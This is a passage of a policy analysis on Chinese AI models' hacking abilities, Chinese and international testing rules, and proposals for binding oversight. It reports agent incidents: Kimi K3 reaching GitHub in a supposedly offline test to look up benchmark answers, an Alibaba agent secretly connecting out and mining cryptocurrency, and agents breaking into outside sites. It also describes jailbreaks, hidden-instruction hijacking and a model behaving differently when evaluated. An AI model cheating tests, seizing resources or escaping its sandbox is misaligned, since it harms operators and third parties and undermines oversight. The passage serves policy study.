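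A lag measured in months can understate the difference in ability. CAISI used ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores a model on how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. The last two were already out when GLM-5.2 appeared. AISI counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and says its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match them.

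On the other hand, the Chinese models are cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one full-length run on its network range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts only help if DeepSeek can sometimes succeed, but many real targets are easier than AISI's.

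### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that date.

K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading American models. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result. The strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

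K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, which shows that it can sometimes attack a small, badly defended company without help once it is inside the network. The result is a poor guide to how often it would succeed, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and its builders had included a working attack route.

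The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the two institutes could run, so they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They tested only hacking, so the assessment provides no evidence about whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

The evidence on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is more mixed. The Reuters story *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, published in The Straits Times, reports that Irregular, the company behind the test environments in Anthropic's incidents, tested the model on 13 multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment. Yet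 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, against 14% for its own Mythos. A model could be nearly level with its rivals at exploiting a single flaw and still be well behind at long attacks, as GLM-5.2 appeared to be in AISI's two tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat of its comparison would be useful.

### How well the safeguards hold

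Foreign testers have also examined what these models refuse to do. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals). It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which stated no criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the scores don't show that the model had any dangerous knowledge.

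GLM-5.2 did better on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. None of 31 public attacks worked on it. CAISI's software also developed attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the American models.

Just Security, which argues for restricting Chinese models, reports that an earlier DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts capability with safety, based on an outside evaluation of GLM-5.2.

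CAISI says its results set only a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. The difference between GLM-5.2's moderate robustness and the DeepSeek model's near-total compliance therefore matters little for a competent criminal, but it does matter for ordinary users who would never modify a model.

### What Chinese law requires

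China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, companies register before launch. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

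A technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024, set out what the assessment involves. A national standard has since taken its place. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and violations of privacy. The developer has to do the following, among other things:

- Build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks.
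- Have people check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, of which 90% must be acceptable.
- Build a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and show that it refuses at least 95% of a sample.

This is a duty to test with a pass mark, which neither California nor New York has. But the test covers only the content of written answers. None of the 31 categories requires the developer to find out whether an AI agent can break into a network or get around its developer's controls. A pass mark of 90% allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be reasonable for offensive remarks but not for instructions on making a nerve agent. The document's opening tells developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but the document sets no test for any of these.

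The AI Safety Governance Framework covers catastrophic risk more fully but has no legal force. The standards committee published it in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version discusses loss of control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends ways to reduce these risks. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening AI risk monitoring and assessment but does not specify any tests for developers to run.

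Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models that the government considers "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. In November, an official at China's top economic planning body said the agency was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

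The proposed export ban could change Chinese testing more than the safety framework has. To ban the export of models that can attack a power grid, officials need a way to identify them, so the ban might lead to compulsory capability tests. However, its purpose is to keep strong models inside China, so it presumably wouldn't affect a dangerous model that nobody exported.

### The five questions applied to China

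The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. China's answers to the five questions about oversight therefore depend on whether the model is in public service:

| Question | Service open to the Chinese public | Model kept inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test? | Yes for content; apparently none for hacking, biological or loss-of-control risk | Apparently none |
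| Independent tester? | In part: the regulator asks its own questions | No |
| Access on demand? | Yes, for regulators carrying out an inspection | Unclear |
| Duty to report incidents? | In part | In part |
| Power to enforce? | Yes, including suspension of the service | Only under general laws |

The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that CAC officials test companies' models themselves by asking them batches of questions. These tests are independent of the companies, but they also assess content. The Interim Measures require providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give inspectors technical help. These requirements are firmer than any the American or British institutes can impose.

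The duty to report incidents comes mostly from general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025. Network operators have to report larger incidents, such as a leak of more than a million people's data, usually within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. If an agent being tested by a Chinese developer broke into another Chinese company's network and caused an incident that large, the victim would clearly have to report it. It is less clear whether the developer would have to, since the damage would be on someone else's network.

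By the strict standard, oversight in China is weak. American federal oversight is also weak, since the answer is "no" on four of the five. Neither country's national rules would have required anyone to test the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

These answers describe published law. A Chinese company would also find it hard to refuse a private request from a ministry, much as Japanese companies treat official guidance as an order. The government may already be testing models for dangerous capabilities through such requests, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

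### What institutes and companies publish

The clearest evidence of Chinese work on catastrophic risk comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. An accompanying technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), describes tests of Chinese and American models for seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical misuse, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research.

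The laboratory sorted results into green, yellow and red zones, where red means that developers should stop. No model reached the red zone. All stayed in the green zone for hacking and uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models on biology and chemistry. The laboratory tested for much the same dangers as Western evaluators do, so Chinese researchers know about these dangers and have methods for measuring them.

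Newer models have made the findings out of date. A year after the laboratory rated every model in the green zone for hacking, Kimi K3 completed AISI's network attack test. The laboratory is not wholly independent, because it also trains its own models, and it cannot require companies to hand theirs over.

Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments covering safety teams and adversarial testing. Neither set of commitments has a penalty for breaking it.

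The promises have led to uneven disclosure in model reports. The supplement to DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included a safety assessment, but it concentrated on harmful answers and jailbreaks. Z.ai reported coding results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 but, as CAISI notes, nothing on hacking, agent hijacking or safeguards.

Two months later, Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 very differently. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published scores on two hacking benchmarks, including ExploitBench, and had vetted security partners evaluate the model. Ding and Anderson report that it also warned organisations about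 weaknesses in their systems before releasing the weights.

Two weeks is short, though outside evaluators of some Anthropic models had only one week. The controls were also weaker than the delay might suggest. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the offensive tasks it was given, and Anthropic got past the model's safeguards with fairly simple techniques.

By November, several companies were trying to make their models worse at cyberattacks. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This makes sense for open weights, because a user can switch off a refusal far more easily than add a skill the model lacks. The effect isn't permanent, though. AISI, summarizing an October study of open-weight biological models, wrote that removing dangerous material from the training data worked well but that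 further training could undo it. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect". The companies' claims need outside checks, since a developer that wants to keep exporting its models has good reason to call them harmless.

### Not tested, or not published?

CAISI established only that Z.ai published nothing about hacking tests of GLM-5.2. Z.ai may have run none, or run them and withheld the results, or a state body may have run them in secret. The change with GLM-5.3 doesn't show what happened in June either, because ExploitBench is a public test that Z.ai could have started using at any time.

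The three cases would require different remedies. Companies that don't test their models should be required to do so, and those that test but don't publish the results should be required to disclose them. If the government already has the results, the remedy is an arrangement for sharing warnings abroad. Western commentators often assume that a company that hasn't published test results hasn't run any tests, which makes a testing requirement look like the only remedy.

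The absence of published hacking scores for GLM-5.2 is still some evidence that they would be unflattering, since companies like to publish flattering results and Z.ai readily compared the model's coding with Anthropic's. But it is weaker evidence than the absence of coding scores would be, because a dangerous skill is awkward to advertise, particularly in China, where the authorities may respond by stopping exports.

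### Two incidents

The lack of published test results makes first-hand accounts of failures more valuable. One of the most informative came from China before the American incidents of July. In *Let It Flow* (2025), a research team affiliated with Alibaba described training an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers, and the team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. The team then matched the alarms to the agent's actions. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency, though its task required neither.

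The account is candid, but it takes up a short passage of a long technical paper. It complicates Reuters' conclusion, in the story carried by The Straits Times, that there was no evidence of Chinese-powered agents escaping their operators' control as agents at American companies had. ROME is not known to have attacked another organisation, but it did make a connection out of its environment that its operators had not intended, which is how the trouble at OpenAI began.

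The Kimi K3 incident happened in an American company's test. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier Security, a start-up, was testing the model on defensive tasks that the company believed were cut off from the internet. K3 reached GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's official files and searched them for the answers. People then disputed whether the model or the configuration was at fault.

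Ding and Anderson describe the same kind of event as K3 "breaking out" of a test environment from AISI. They may mean only that the tester used AISI's free software, since AISI's list of posts included no report of such an escape as of mid-November. Going by eSecurity Planet's account, "breaking out" is too strong, because the environment was already open, as it was in Anthropic's tests. The model used that opening to cheat and did not try to break into other companies' sites.

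### Two readings of the same evidence

Many Western critics hold that Chinese models get less testing for catastrophic risk than American ones, and the published record supports them. The tests required by Chinese law cover content, and Z.ai released the strongest open-weight model at the time without a hacking score. Foreign testers found that the safeguards on the best Chinese models allowed hacking tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government institutes access to models before release, sometimes with safeguards off. Chinese developers have no publicly known comparable arrangement.

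Others object that this picture exaggerates how unregulated China is. A Chinese company must register a chatbot before offering it to the public, and the regulator can inspect it or shut it down. An American company has no such federal duty, and most of the US testing that critics admire is voluntary. The worst known accidents of 2026 also happened in American and British tests, though a Chinese developer might never have looked for such accidents or published them.

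The two readings conflict less than their supporters think, because one is about dangerous capabilities and the other is about state control. The Chinese government has strong powers over AI companies and has so far used them mainly to control speech. If it decided to require hacking tests before release, it could probably do so faster than Congress. The available evidence supports the critics' claims about public tests, but not their conclusion that Chinese developers or officials are doing nothing in private.

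### Which Chinese models outsiders can test

Foreign governments know as much as they do about Chinese models because the developers publish the weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission. Having the weights also gives testers white-box access and lets them repeat runs as often as their budget allows.

This access comes too late to prevent a release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 appeared on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai put the weights online. The assessment of K3 came a few days before its weights were due, but neither institute had any power to delay them. Outside tests can still give defenders a useful warning. Ding and Anderson cite a CrowdStrike finding that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

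Having the weights doesn't remove the ordinary problems of testing either. LatchBio, a company that tests models on biology, found in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* that K3 remarked on being evaluated far more often than other models. Its refusals in a test may therefore not reliably predict its behaviour in use.

Chinese companies may also stop releasing their models' weights. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without them, and the proposed export rules could lead other companies to do the same. Withholding weights would make misuse harder, because there would be fewer uncontrolled copies and Alibaba can monitor and ban users of its own servers. It would also limit AISI and CAISI to whatever access Alibaba chose to sell them, so foreign governments might know less about Chinese models.

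Outsiders can't test unreleased or military systems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devotes an annex of its report on Chinese AI to Zhipu and the cyber force of the People's Liberation Army, and adds a classified annex. The committee is a political body that wants to reduce American use of Chinese models, but its interest in the military is reasonable. A version of Zhipu's GLM trained for the army could be stronger at hacking than the one CAISI downloaded, and measuring the lag between public models would not reveal it. Chinese officials could raise the same concern about whatever the Pentagon has built from American models.

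## How governments cooperate on testing now

Governments that test frontier models share methods, and a few share staff or access to models. None of their published arrangements lets one state inspect or stop an unsafe test in another. The European Union comes closest, because its AI Office has powers in every member state. Elsewhere, governments depend on the country hosting a test, or the company running it, to warn them.

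Going by their public descriptions, the main arrangements offer the following:

| Arrangement | What the parties exchange | Right to see a test abroad? | Right to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network, ten members | Methods and joint exercises | No | No |
| UK–US agreement, 2024 | Research, staff, model access and joint tests | Only by consent | No |
| UK–Australia agreement, May 2026 | Evaluation practices and research findings | No | No |
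| UK–Germany statement, June 2026 | A general promise to collaborate | No | No |
| US–China channel and dialogue | News of incidents and views on risk | No | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | Summaries of research, and discussion | No | No |

OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Australia and the United States both belong to the International Network, but nothing in the network's published statements entitled Australia to be told about the break-in.

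### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the network later did the same. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a move towards comparable ways of measuring capabilities and risks, and away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks. The UK now coordinates the network, and its technology ministry, DSIT, wants to help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI".

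China is the most important non-member, since its companies build some of the strongest open-weight models. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which host or are building large data centres for foreign companies, are not members either. Neither is India, although the members arranged to meet at its AI summit in February 2026.

The network can't give its members powers they lack at home. AISI and CAISI test commercial models by agreement with the developers, so neither can promise a partner access that a developer has refused. The members also have their own interests. After hosting a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, CAISI said it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

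### The joint test of agents

The network's most ambitious published work is a joint exercise in testing agents, which AISI announced in July 2025. Japan's AI Safety Institute lists it as the third such exercise, after one on testing language models in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) names participants from nine of the ten members, all except the United States.

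Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave each of two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, which it had to ignore. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to handle badly. For example, an agent told to post the tweets in a file might find a password in one of them.

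The agents' tools only simulated their effects, so when an agent "sent" stolen money, no real money moved. This made the test less realistic, but an agent that misbehaved could not hurt anyone outside the test.

The larger, closed-weight model passed 46% of its tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across the languages. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Seah and colleagues don't name either model. Both did much worse than the models in the previous exercise, where the models only held conversations, but the two exercises used different models and tasks.

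Agents could fail a task without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use their tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each figure comes from a single run. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so small differences between languages mean little.

The exercise was more informative about graders. People and two other models graded the agents' work separately. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the models classed the request as harmless. They also tended to pass an agent that began a harmful job and then paused to ask a question, which the people counted as partial compliance.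 If two governments ran the same test, the one that used a model for grading could therefore report a safer agent than the one that used people.

The human graders also could not always agree with each other on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it, or whether unblocking a website is unsafe. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on such cases before the test starts. They also found that graders need to read an agent's whole sequence of actions, because an agent can reason or act unsafely and still reach a harmless result.

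Other lessons were more practical:

- Simulated tools need to behave like real ones. Agents kept using GitHub's normal search syntax on an imitation that didn't support it.
- Translators have to keep the task and its tools consistent. If they change a person's name in one and not the other, the tool may fail and make the agent look incompetent.
- An agent needs some control software around it, for example to stop it repeating the same failed action forever.

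Two institutes varied the test. South Korea's institute changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also tested models of different sizes, and the larger ones generally passed more often. France's institute rewrote the judge's instructions because the judge had to work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew.

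AISI led the other strand, on cybersecurity. Its analysis included the effects of varying the agent's prompt and of bugs in the virtual machines, both of which can change a score even if the model stays the same.

Seah and colleagues say that agent testing is so new that the members first needed to understand its methods, so the results were not the main aim. That was sensible, but it makes the exercise less useful to regulators, who could not use a pass rate from two unnamed models to decide whether a particular product should go on sale.

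### What the members have agreed

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus that the network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, publish enough for others to repeat it and state how uncertain the result is. They should also check their work, for example by reading transcripts, and consider different languages and cultures. None of the eight points covers how to contain a model during a test.

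The members left five questions open:

- Does an evaluation need a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short?
- Which information should they share?
- How flexible should a standard report form be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it?

The third question matters most for cooperation because a state needs the details of a foreign test to check it, and the details of a hacking or biological test may help an attacker. In July, Canada's institute proposed being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that proposal, along with contributions from Singapore on testing systems and from France on priorities. France's advice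 is to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision.

The network (NAAIMES) also finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), at a meeting in Seoul in July. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. Under the guidance, evaluators who adjust their prompts to improve a model's performance should do so on one part of the test, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, and report results only from questions they have set aside. Otherwise they risk fitting the prompts to particular questions and overstating the model's ability.

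Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they may need a different prompt for each model, since a prompt that works well for one may show little of what another can do. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance and still get different scores for the same model because they used different prompts.

The guidance does not cover agents, sandbox configuration, attempts to break safeguards, tests of propensity or the interpretation of results, though it refers readers to other publications for some of these. The network has therefore agreed least on the kind of tests that caused the trouble in 2026. Its members plan to cover agents next.

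The guidance is voluntary, even where it is relevant. It suggests disabling internet access when a test doesn't need it, as a precaution against cheating. AISI, the network's coordinator, announced the guidance on 23 July. Two days later, agents in an AISI test began using their internet access against real people. AISI had wanted the agents to be able to download tools, so it might have argued that the test needed internet access.

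### Agreements between two institutes

Pairs of governments have cooperated more closely than the network has. In their April 2024 agreement, the British and American institutes promised to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange experts. That year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3. They have also written a joint paper on analysing the logs of agent tests.

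Model access is the most valuable item on that list because an institute that can run the model itself can repeat its partner's tests instead of trusting the partner's prompts, budget and grading. But both institutes presumably need a developer's consent to share its unreleased models. Working together on Kimi K3 also did not give them any power to delay the release of its weights.

The newer British agreements appear to be more limited. AISI describes the May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute as a plan to collaborate on best practices in evaluation and share research findings. The June joint statement with Germany is about collaborating to make advanced AI safe and its risks well understood. AISI's summaries don't mention access to models or exchanges of staff. A foreign government might still learn of a dangerous test through these contacts, because people who work together tend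 to talk, but it would be relying on their goodwill.

### Accepting another country's test

Mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's test results in place of its own, would go further than current cooperation. Developers would not have to repeat similar tests in every market, and a small country without a testing institute could use a larger country's results.

Chemical safety testing is a precedent for cooperation between governments. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have had to accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and standards of laboratory practice. Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country. The system works because a toxicity test is much the same in Japan as in France.

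Suppose South Korea, which requires developers to test, wanted to accept a hacking test from AISI. The two governments would first have to standardise several things:

- **The model.** They need to know which saved version AISI tested, and whether its safeguards were on.
- **The method.** This includes the token budget, the tools, the number of runs and the rule for scoring an agent that cheats.
- **The sandbox.** Korea would want a minimum level of isolation, or it could end up encouraging unsafe tests abroad.
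- **The tester.** Somebody has to decide which organisations are competent, and inspect them.
- **The consequences.** A score of 30% is no use to a regulator who doesn't know whether 30% is too high.

The network's guidance partly covers the first two. Under the guidance, evaluators should record the model version, safeguards and settings, and run each question several times, but it doesn't set a budget or a number of runs. It doesn't cover the sandbox or what results mean, and it doesn't create a system for approving testers.

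Their domestic laws also differ widely. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI site, notes that the EU and China have chosen to regulate AI while the United States and some others prefer different tools. If a country does not require testing, it has no requirement that a foreign test could meet.

Even when recognition works, it raises the chance of missing a dangerous ability because fewer institutes test the model. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of two institutes has a 30% chance of missing such an ability. If both test the model and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If one accepts the other's result without testing, the chance is 30%. Real institutes share software and methods, so their mistakes are partly the same and a second test helps less than this. It still has some value, particularly if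 a developer can choose which country tests first and picks the one with the easiest test.

The accepting state would not automatically gain the right to watch the test or stop it. It could demand the logs, or an inspection of the sandbox, as a condition of accepting the result. A developer would have a reason to agree if it wanted the certificate, but not if it never intended to sell the model there.

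### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise existing research in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others. Its first two meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

The two bodies matter to testing mainly because China and most other countries outside the International Network can take part in them. The panel could give these governments a common account of what tests can show. Neither body tests models or inspects those who do. The General Assembly also asked the panel not to prescribe policy, so even a clear warning from it would not oblige anyone to change a test.

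### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have only one arrangement designed to carry warnings about AI between them, and it dates from September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' teams discussed AI that month during trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. At a summit in Washington a few days later, presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

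Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The summer's break-ins support the case for a channel between the American and Chinese governments. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by agents into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A quick call might prevent retaliation for a badly run test.

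But the governments have not published a definition of an "incident" or said who will answer the call. The Chinese social media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reported after the summit, citing the Chinese side of the negotiations, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. It listed what the two sides needed to settle:

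1. They need common grades of risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control over a model.
2. They need rules for reporting, covering which events to report, how soon, with what information and what happens if one side fails to report.
3. They should bring more countries into the discussion.

The second item would make the channel much more useful, but a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Even with a one-hour deadline, Washington could not have told Beijing anything during the nine days before OpenAI realised its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. American federal law doesn't require companies to report such incidents to the government, so the call might depend on a company choosing to do so.

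#### What happened in November

The leaders met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. As Bessent described it, the understanding covers the use of AI in military operations but not testing.

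China's account was vaguer. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which found no major breakthrough, reports that China promised more cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

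The next session of the dialogue was separate from the summit. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session went ahead or what it produced.

Testing was probably on the agenda. Earlier in November, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Three days before the planned session, Abiri suggested on the Chinese news site Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. An exchange of practices would be useful because China is outside the International Network, but each government would still decide alone whether to use what it had learned.

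The dialogue is also vulnerable to trade disputes. The same officials negotiate over tariffs and chips, so the AI talks could stop if the trade truce breaks down. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump also does not want the talks to lead to common rules. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

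## Proposals for binding international oversight and how compliance could be checked

A binding scheme has to give countries or companies a reason to let inspectors in, because no existing arrangement can force them to. Most proposals would make access to something a reluctant country wants, such as advanced chips or foreign customers, conditional on inspections. Others focus on the developer, because a regulator may have authority over its contracts and head office even when it runs its tests abroad.

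| Design | Members | Duties | Inspector's access | Sanction | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | States | Regulate AI to a common standard | To the state's laws and regulator | Import bans, and perhaps no chips | A large economy is hard to shut out |
| Agency modelled on the nuclear one | States | Report and control large training runs | To usage reports and data centres | No advanced chips | Needs large runs to stay large |
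| Consortium of evaluators | Developers and evaluators | Coordinate tests and share methods | Whatever developers agree to | None over non-members | Developers help to run it |
| Independent auditing | Developers, auditors and a body that oversees auditors | Open safety practices to checks | To models, records and staff | A bad report; lost contracts or insurance | A developer can refuse unless a law compels it |
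| American standard that others join | US developers first, then other countries | Pass American tests | Whatever US rules provide | Loss of US market or technology | Others must trust Washington |
| Embedded evaluators | A company and its chosen evaluator | Let the evaluator work inside | Close to that of staff | Bad publicity | The company can end it |

Only independent auditing and embedded evaluation have got as far as public promises from leading developers.

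### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual companies to their own governments. It would work like this:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each state's rules meet them.
3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified ones.
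4. They can also refuse to sell those states specialised chips and other inputs.

The organisation could certify only states that adopt both trade measures, so a state that wanted the certificate would have to help isolate those without one.

Certification would raise the expected cost of leaving for a developer. In the earlier hypothetical example, a firm that saved $3 billion from weaker rules would move, because its expected cost was only $1.3 billion, made up of $0.3 billion for the move and a 20% chance of losing a $5 billion market. If the certified states together bought $20 billion of its products, the expected cost would rise to $4.3 billion, and the firm would stay.

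Governments may object to foreigners judging their laws. The proposal partly answers this, since each state would still write its own rules and send its own inspectors into companies. Civil aviation already works this way. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* explains that the International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards in 19 technical annexes, while national regulators enforce them. But a small country that would lose access to chips by staying out may feel it has little choice about joining.

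The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer inspecting a shipment of machine parts can't easily tell which country's AI model designed them. A model that a company keeps for internal use may never contribute to an exported product. The chip ban would affect that company too, because it needs chips whether or not it sells anything.

Certification could extend to contract testers if the common standard covered sandbox isolation. A country that hosted a careless contractor would then risk losing its certificate, and with it access to the chips its other industries use. That would give the country a reason to inspect a contractor it might otherwise ignore.

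Regroup Playbook also recommends handling accidents the way aviation does. Pilots, airlines and manufacturers report near misses without fear that a court will use the reports against them, although regulators still punish gross negligence and wilful misconduct. An AI tester might be more willing to report an escape on those terms. Somebody would have to decide what counts as gross negligence, and the summer's cases suggest that this would be contentious. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that someone had taken over its package server, and inspectors might disagree about whether that was an honest mistake or gross negligence.

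### A softer version, from banking

Bank regulation is a less coercive model. The Basel Committee sets standards that national supervisors apply, and there is no global bank regulator. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI that developers use internally, which many laws don't cover. Each country would have a coordinator that receives reports of dangerous abilities, losses of control and security breaches, and passes them to working groups ready to respond. Coordinators would use a shared report format and recognise one another's work.

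The proposal also scores how much damage a model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

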